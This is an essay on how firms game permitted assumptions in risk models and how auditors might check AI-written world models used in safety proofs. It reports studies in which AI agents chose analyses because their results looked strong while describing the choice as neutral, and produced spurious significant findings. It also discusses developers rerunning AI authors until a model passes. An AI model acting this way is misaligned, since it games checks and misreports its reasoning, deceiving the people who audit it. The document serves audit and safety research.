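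If the cautious model is right, reporting the optimistic one costs the bank an average of 1.2 million a year in fines, which is more than it saves. A safe bank expects to pay only 0.12 million, so it still benefits from reporting the optimistic model.

This doesn't work when the models differ only on extreme losses. Suppose they give the same chances for all losses up to 10 percent of a bank's loans, and the bank has capital of 6 percent. Any loss big enough to show that the optimistic model was wrong would bankrupt the bank, leaving it unable to pay a fine. Colliard considers three solutions. The regulator could require enough capital for the bank to survive such a loss and pay the fine, reward banks that report cautious models, or promise to rescue failed banks only if they had reported cautiously. All three are expensive, and the last would be hard to defend to taxpayers.

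The same limit applies to nuclear plants. A Tokyo court once ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay 13 trillion yen, far more than they could have paid.

If a bank's trading losses exceed its risk model's estimates too often, its capital requirement can rise by up to a third, and it may have to revise the model. Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, studied 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that these penalties do very little to deter underreporting of risk. Banks that had underreported risk more often were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After the United States changed its trading-risk rules in 2013, underreporting rose by 50 percent and reported risk fell by 35 percent.

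That fits Colliard's prediction that tighter rules produce more optimistic models. But the sample is small, and the new rules took effect for American banks at the same time, so something else in American markets could explain part of the change. Sizova also finds that better supervision can reduce the problem.

The penalty is weak partly because a year of trading is a short test. Suppose a bank claims that losses will exceed its estimate on 1 day in 100, but the true rate is 2 in 100. If the supervisor acts only when losses exceed the estimate on at least five days in a 250-day year, and the days are independent, the bank will avoid action about 44 percent of the time.

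The trigger for a penalty matters as much as its size. Leitner and Yilmaz consider fining a bank for any failed project, or only for a project it knew was bad. A fine for any failure encourages the bank to learn more, but may also deter it from good projects. A fine that depends on what the bank knew doesn't deter good projects, but it gives the bank a reason not to find out which ones are bad.

Rules about personal responsibility can have the same effect. Chubu Electric disciplined seven former executives but not Kingo Hayashi, the president who resigned, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*. That may well be fair to him, but an executive who expects to be judged this way is safer not asking how his staff chose the waves. TEPCO's executives spent years in court over a calculation that a company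 less interested in the answer would never have run.

### Is gaming the usual route?

Most of the choices in the table were permitted or at least arguable, but Chubu Electric gave a false account of its method and Volkswagen used a defeat device. Those two cases are evidence against the idea that a company that wants a better result from its model usually gets it without falsifying anything.

Counting known cases can't show how common gaming is relative to falsification, because some kinds of cases are easier to detect than others. Suppose 100 companies falsify their results and 100 game their models. If investigators expose 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, gaming will make up a quarter of the known cases, although it makes up half of all cases. If they expose 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, it will make up three-quarters of the known cases.

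The known cases could make gaming look either rarer or more common than it is, relative to falsification. One document or witness can prove that a company lied, but proving that it gamed a model requires showing why it made a choice, so gaming is easier to miss. But permitted choices often appear in public records, where researchers can examine a whole industry at once. Badgley and colleagues could check 65 California forest projects from their paperwork, though paperwork would not have exposed a competent forger. Some apparent gaming may also be falsification that nobody has reported yet. Before the 2025 tip, an outsider who suspected Chubu Electric's figures would probably have blamed its assumptions.

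The Gujarat experiment avoids much of this problem because the researchers checked a random sample of plants under the old system instead of waiting for scandals. They found false passes in 29 percent of readings, so outright falsification can be very common where nobody checks. But the readings were auditors' measurements rather than companies' own models, and the study did not count permitted choices. The German and Californian studies did measure favourable estimates, but not how often anyone invented data.

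Nobody has counted how often risk models are gamed through permitted assumptions and how often through falsified data. That would require a random sample of models from one industry, with access to the working files and original data behind each. The current evidence supports saying that gaming often relies on permitted assumptions, but not that it usually does.

The balance probably also varies with the rules. A company has little reason to lie if a permitted choice gives it the answer it wants. If the rules permit fewer choices, some companies will accept the worse result and others will start to falsify. Hamaoka's staff, for example, turned to Method 2 only after the NRA demanded tougher assumptions.

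## Auditing the assumptions in AI-written world models

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. The proof would need a formal description of the system's surroundings, which an AI might well write. A developer that wanted its system to pass would then supply the assumptions behind its own safety check, much as banks and nuclear operators did.

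### What a safety proof covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss a failure and conditions can change after the test. They want a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
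- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification within the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, and should err towards caution where it can't be exact. But the guarantee applies only within the model. If the model leaves out rain, a proof that a car stops in time doesn't show that it will do so on a wet road.

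The verifier is the easiest part to trust because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, even when finding it took enormous effort. No comparable program can check that the world model matches the world.

### A car that must stop within 45 metres

Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and takes half a second to react to an obstacle. The car's stopping distance is

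distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where v is the speed, t the delay, μ the tyre friction and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. With friction of 0.8 it needs about 25 metres more, or 35 in total. With friction of 0.4 it needs 51 more, or 61 in total.

The specification requires the car to stop within 45 metres. The developer has genuine friction measurements from summer tests, all close to 0.8, so the world model uses 0.8 and the verifier correctly proves that the car meets the specification. On a wet road with friction of 0.4, the car is still travelling at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h) at 45 metres.

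All four kinds of choice can produce a false assurance of this sort:

| Choice | Favourable version | Distance | Less favourable version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data window | Summer tests, friction 0.8 | 35 m | Wet-road tests, friction 0.4 | 61 m |
| Parameter estimate | Delay of 0.5 s, friction 0.6 | 44 m | Delay of 0.6 s, friction 0.6 | 46 m |
| Excluded scenario | No ice, friction 0.8 | 35 m | Ice, friction 0.1 | 214 m |
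| Simplification | Average of dry and wet days, friction 0.6 | 44 m | Wet days on their own, friction 0.4 | 61 m |

A tenth of a second is enough to change whether the car passes. Using the average is worse, because a car that fails on every wet day still passes if half the days are dry.

### World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

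- **Level 0:** there is no explicit world model.
- **Level 1:** the model is a trained simulator that nobody can see inside.
- **Level 2:** an AI learns models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already use.
- **Level 3:** human experts audit the whole model, which an AI may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
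- **Level 5:** the specification has to hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary.

Level 5 can't be used for the car, because no car stops within 45 metres in every possible world. For complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that includes probabilities. They place this approach at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program.

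The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set out to build the tools for this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that planned a language and platform in which people could maintain formal world models and check proofs. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, the original version from early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in business- and safety-critical fields.

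The programme has since changed course. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the second phase of its planned machine-learning research shortly before the application deadline because it expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of the capabilities it had meant to fund. ARIA then widened the work on the platform and moved towards practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on Android devices.

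Engineers have written down most of the rules that software and chips follow, so these are a sensible place to start. But starting there avoids the hardest part of the original proposal. A proof about a program needs few assumptions about weather, drivers or markets, so proving programs correct would be weak evidence that an AI can write a reliable model of a road.

### Logs and stated reasons

A developer can log every step an AI takes in writing a world model, so an auditor could require every version of the model, the result each one gave and the reason for each rejection. For the car, the log might include a wet-road version, its 61-metre result and whatever reason the AI gave for dropping it.

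The results in such a log deserve more trust than the agent's stated reasons. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, for the most compelling finding in the survey data on immigration and welfare. The agent tried the same regression on six measures of support for welfare and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". But during the search, it had described its work as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

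They then reran the agent on samples of the data. It chose the same analysis in about 16 percent of the samples where that analysis looked at least as strong as it had originally, and in about 6 percent of the others. The result was influencing the agent's choice, regardless of what the agent had written.

Some agents also adjusted their findings for the number of analyses they had tried, but these adjustments were too erratic to rely on. Across samples from a single dataset, the number of tests counted by GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, ranged from 6 to 194.

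A log can also be incomplete. A developer could try out assumptions in an unrecorded session, then write instructions that lead the AI author to the one with the most favorable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. For now, an auditor would partly have to take the developer's word that the log was complete.

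### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to use logged alternatives. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, measures how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of other analyses that a reviewer would accept:

m = 2 × the smaller of these two shares: accepted analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and accepted analyses with a result at or above it

An ordinary p-value concerns what would happen if the same analysis met different data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

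AI agents can generate the analyses for comparison, a procedure Miao and colleagues call Agentic Bootstrap. They ran 60 agents on the immigration survey, with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions. The agents produced more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 passed review. Human researchers had reported 897 results from the same survey, and 13.5 percent of these had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if the researchers had picked acceptable analyses at random.

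An auditor might have agents write 1,000 acceptable world models from the car's test records. If the submitted model gave a stopping distance of 35 metres and only 15 of the 1,000 gave 35 metres or less, its m-value would be 0.03, and the auditor would have good reason to ask about it. But if the records came only from summer tests, nearly all 1,000 models would give about 35 metres and the submitted one would look ordinary. The m-value can expose an unusual choice, but not a mistake shared by the whole comparison set.

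The m-value also depends on how the auditor instructs the agents. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme views could make an extreme result look normal. They also repeated the immigration experiment and found that agents assigned different beliefs still diverged when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but not when they ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Newer agents may therefore need something other than an assigned belief to explore a wide range of assumptions.

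A result can look ordinary even if it was selected. The regression that GPT-6-Luna favoured when it looked strong had an m-value of 0.23, so an auditor who relied only on the m-value would have accepted it.

### Replaying the author

Gunsilius and colleagues' own method doesn't rely on the agent's reasons or on a set of rival analyses. Once an agent has reported an analysis and its p-value, they take four steps:

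1. Run the agent's finished code on many random samples of the data.
2. Separate the samples in which the code gives a p-value at least as low as the original from the rest.
3. Reset the agent and give it samples from both groups, with the original instructions.
4. Count how often it chooses the same analysis in each group.

If the result had no influence on the choice, the two rates should be about equal. If they differ, the p-value needs correcting:

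corrected p = (p × a) ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Here, a is how often the agent repeats its choice when the analysis looks at least as good as it originally did, and b is how often it does so when the analysis looks worse. For example, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and reported a p-value of 0.025. It repeated its choice in 12.6 percent of the samples where the analysis looked at least as good and 7.2 percent of those where it looked worse, which raises the p-value to 0.043.

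The need for a correction can be much greater. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant finding 54 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the agent. For GPT-6-Luna, the worst of them, the correction reduced the rate from 98 percent to 5.1 percent, close to the 5 percent false-positive rate of a sound test.

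In the minimum-wage experiment, GPT-6-Luna's analyses also passed ordinary review, with two frontier AI models judging up to 99.5 percent of them methodologically sound.

Replay loses some real findings. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for a test fixed in advance. The method also needs independent units, such as separate people or restaurants, and does not cover time series or spatial data. This rules out many of the records used to build a world model, such as road weather, which is related from one day to the next and between neighbouring roads. Replay also assumes that the agent reports its analysis accurately and chooses in much the same way when it has less data.

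An AI with a fixed habit, such as always using the summer tests whatever they showed, would also escape detection because it would repeat its choice equally often in both groups.

An auditor could adapt the idea by changing the safety limit instead of the data. Two groups of AI authors would get the same test records, but one would have to show that the car stops within 45 metres and the other that it stops within 70. If 80 of 100 authors with the 45-metre limit left out the wet-road tests and only 30 of 100 with the 70-metre limit did, the limit must have influenced the choice. This design is an inference from the European fuel tests, where carmakers' figures changed direction when their incentives did.

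The reruns would have to look genuine. Gunsilius and colleagues found in early trials that agents noticed mismatches between the description of the data and the smaller sample they were given, and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the difference.

### Conservative bounds

An auditor can sometimes avoid the question of motive by working out how wrong an assumption can be before the proof fails. For example, suppose a car provably stops within 45 metres as long as the friction coefficient is at least 0.58. The auditor then only has to check whether friction can fall below 0.58 on the roads where the car will drive, which they can do by measuring it on a rainy day.

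The developer could also replace the single figure with a range and have the verifier prove that the specification holds for every value in it. If the range went down to a friction of 0.4, the car would have to slow to about 17 metres per second to be able to stop within 45 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way, because nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both simple to read and very accurate. The world model would list things a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

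However, if the range includes ice with friction of 0.1, the car can't go faster than about 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. The developer then has a strong reason to argue that ice doesn't belong in the range. The limits of the range are also a permissible assumption, so a developer can game those instead of the friction figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000. The formula accounts for errors that build up over time, but someone still has to estimate ε, and a developer that tested only in summer would probably estimate it too low.

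### Rival models

A second world model, written by someone who has not seen the first, can reveal an assumption that a reviewer would not have thought to question. If one author gets a stopping distance of 35 metres and another gets 61, a reviewer will ask whether they assumed different weather.

Rivals are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each author overlooks wet roads 10 percent of the time. If their oversights are independent, both will overlook wet roads 1 percent of the time. If one author is 50 percent likely to overlook them when the other does, both will do so 5 percent of the time. Language models learn from much of the same text, so 5 percent seems more realistic when both authors are language models.

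Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with an agent from another company, and the two sets led to the same judgment about whether a human result was extreme in 93 percent of cases. This agreement makes the m-value more dependable, but it also suggests that a second company's AI may not think of what the first one missed.

A developer can't tune its instructions to suit a rival model that does not exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers publicly commit to their prompts and procedure, then run them on the next suitable language model released. They tested this with settings that had led models to find nonexistent effects, such as AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. The false finding disappeared with the next model in 73.9 percent of cases on one task and 72.7 percent on another.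 They then preregistered the experiment and repeated it on a model released afterwards, and 6 of 7 false findings disappeared.

An auditor could likewise have another AI rewrite the world model from the same developer instructions and test records. That should catch many results that depend on the quirks of one AI. It would not catch the missing wet-road tests, because the second AI would be misled just as easily by the same summer records.

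### Searching for a counterexample

Auditors can also look directly for a case where the formal description doesn't match what it describes. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) did this for software specifications, using 500 real problems from existing projects.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received only each problem's description and the project's code, and had to write a formal specification of the correct behaviour and a program that provably met it. Three AI auditors then looked for flaws in the specification, for example by searching for faulty programs that would satisfy it and by running the project's existing code to test the specification's assumptions about that code. The specification passed only if a majority accepted it on all five of the criteria below. The columns are three proof tools.

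| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Left out part of the required behaviour | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Ruled out correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Allowed a faulty program | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excluded legitimate inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Made false assumptions about existing code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The auditors rejected about 44 percent of the specifications on average, mostly for leaving something out. A repair often involves several functions, and the AI would describe some correctly and omit the rest. The proof didn't reveal these omissions, because the program did meet the specification as written. TEPCO's tsunami estimate had the same weakness. Its method handled the listed earthquakes fairly well, but the list was too short.

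In another experiment, the agent also had to repair the software. The auditors rejected 92.3 percent of the specifications from failed repairs and 50.5 percent of those from successful ones. About 85 percent of the repairs succeeded, so these rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the rejected specifications came with repairs that passed the project's tests. An audit this strict would delay many working systems but let few bad ones through, since only about 3 percent of the repairs with an accepted specification failed, compared with about 25 percent of those with a rejected one.

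Passing the tests is a fairly weak standard, though. When the agent had no specification, 85 percent of its repairs passed the tests, but only 58.2 percent of all its repairs also survived an adversarial search for differences from the known correct repair.

Ma and colleagues describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence rather than proof, and accept that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what people intended. Software is also unusually easy to check. When building the benchmark, they compared each reference program with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. Nobody can test a car's brakes on that many kinds of road, and a simulator would be another world model with its own assumptions. The low rate of false assumptions about existing code may therefore not carry over to roads or people.

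One of their checks would transfer more easily. Each reference specification had to reject the original faulty program. An auditor could similarly require the car's world model to account for known accidents. A model with friction fixed at 0.8 could not account for a crash caused by a wet road.

### Data from use

Once the car is on the road, every hard stop tests the friction assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to monitor its assumptions while it runs, and to switch to a simpler backup with weaker assumptions when one fails. The car could detect rain or slipping wheels and slow to 17 metres per second. It would need the warning early, because a car that reaches a wet stretch at 20 metres per second cannot stop within 45 metres.

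Brundage and colleagues want audits to work in a similar way. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. The car's approval might lapse, for example, if the developer began selling it in a country with icy winters.

Both measures depend on somebody listing the right assumptions first. Like backtesting, they also work badly for rare events. Wet roads are common enough to expose a bad friction estimate quickly, but the world model for a more powerful AI system might have to be right about a disaster that has never happened.

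### Where AI authors differ from firms

An AI, like a firm, can choose among defensible assumptions based on the results they produce. The incentives are also similar if the developer profits when its system passes, or if training rewards the AI for writing models that pass. These are inferences from the historical cases, which involved no AI-written world models.

An auditor can rerun an AI author many times, which is impossible with a firm, but a developer can also cheaply rerun it to search for a model that passes the safety check. Miao and colleagues' agents produced analyses for about 1.6 cents each. At that price, a developer could generate 1,000 defensible models for about $16. If only one in 200 passes, the developer would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A realistic world model would cost more than a regression, but probably far less than the years of work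 firms put into theirs.

Some checks that worked on firms may not work on an AI. A fine can deter the developer but not the AI, and the developer may not know why the AI picked an assumption. At Hamaoka, staff objected internally and a tip exposed the practice, but an AI working alone has no colleagues to object, so its log may be the only evidence.

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that who pays the auditor also matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

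### Stated assumptions and missing ones

The best argument for formal world models is that they make explicit the beliefs about the world that every approach to safety depends on. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and the public can then challenge those beliefs. Anyone who reads the car's world model can object to its friction value of 0.8, which assumes dry roads. If the developer had reported 10,000 successful test drives instead, it would have relied on the same assumption without having to state it.

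The DTE case suggests that this works best when the rules make a company report its important assumptions separately. An AI-written world model could contain thousands of assumptions, and a regulator could easily miss one that appeared only in the code. It therefore seems reasonable to require developers to list the assumptions that could reverse the verdict, and how much each would have to change to do so.

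But no list can include an assumption that nobody has noticed. If the model has no variable for trailers, the verifier can try every friction value from 0.1 to 0.8 and still miss the case where a heavy trailer pushes the car from behind. An auditor can add the trailer, and a rival author may think of something else, but neither can show that nothing is missing, because a failed search for omissions is evidence only about the places someone looked.

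Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if nobody can write an accurate enough world model, then presumably nobody can ensure safety in any other way either. This is a fair point, but it doesn't make an incomplete model any safer to rely on. They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because an AI might predict enough to carry out its own plan even if nobody could model everything the plan would affect.

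They recommend combining formal guarantees with testing and other layers of defence. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, so that its world model has to be accurate over a shorter period.
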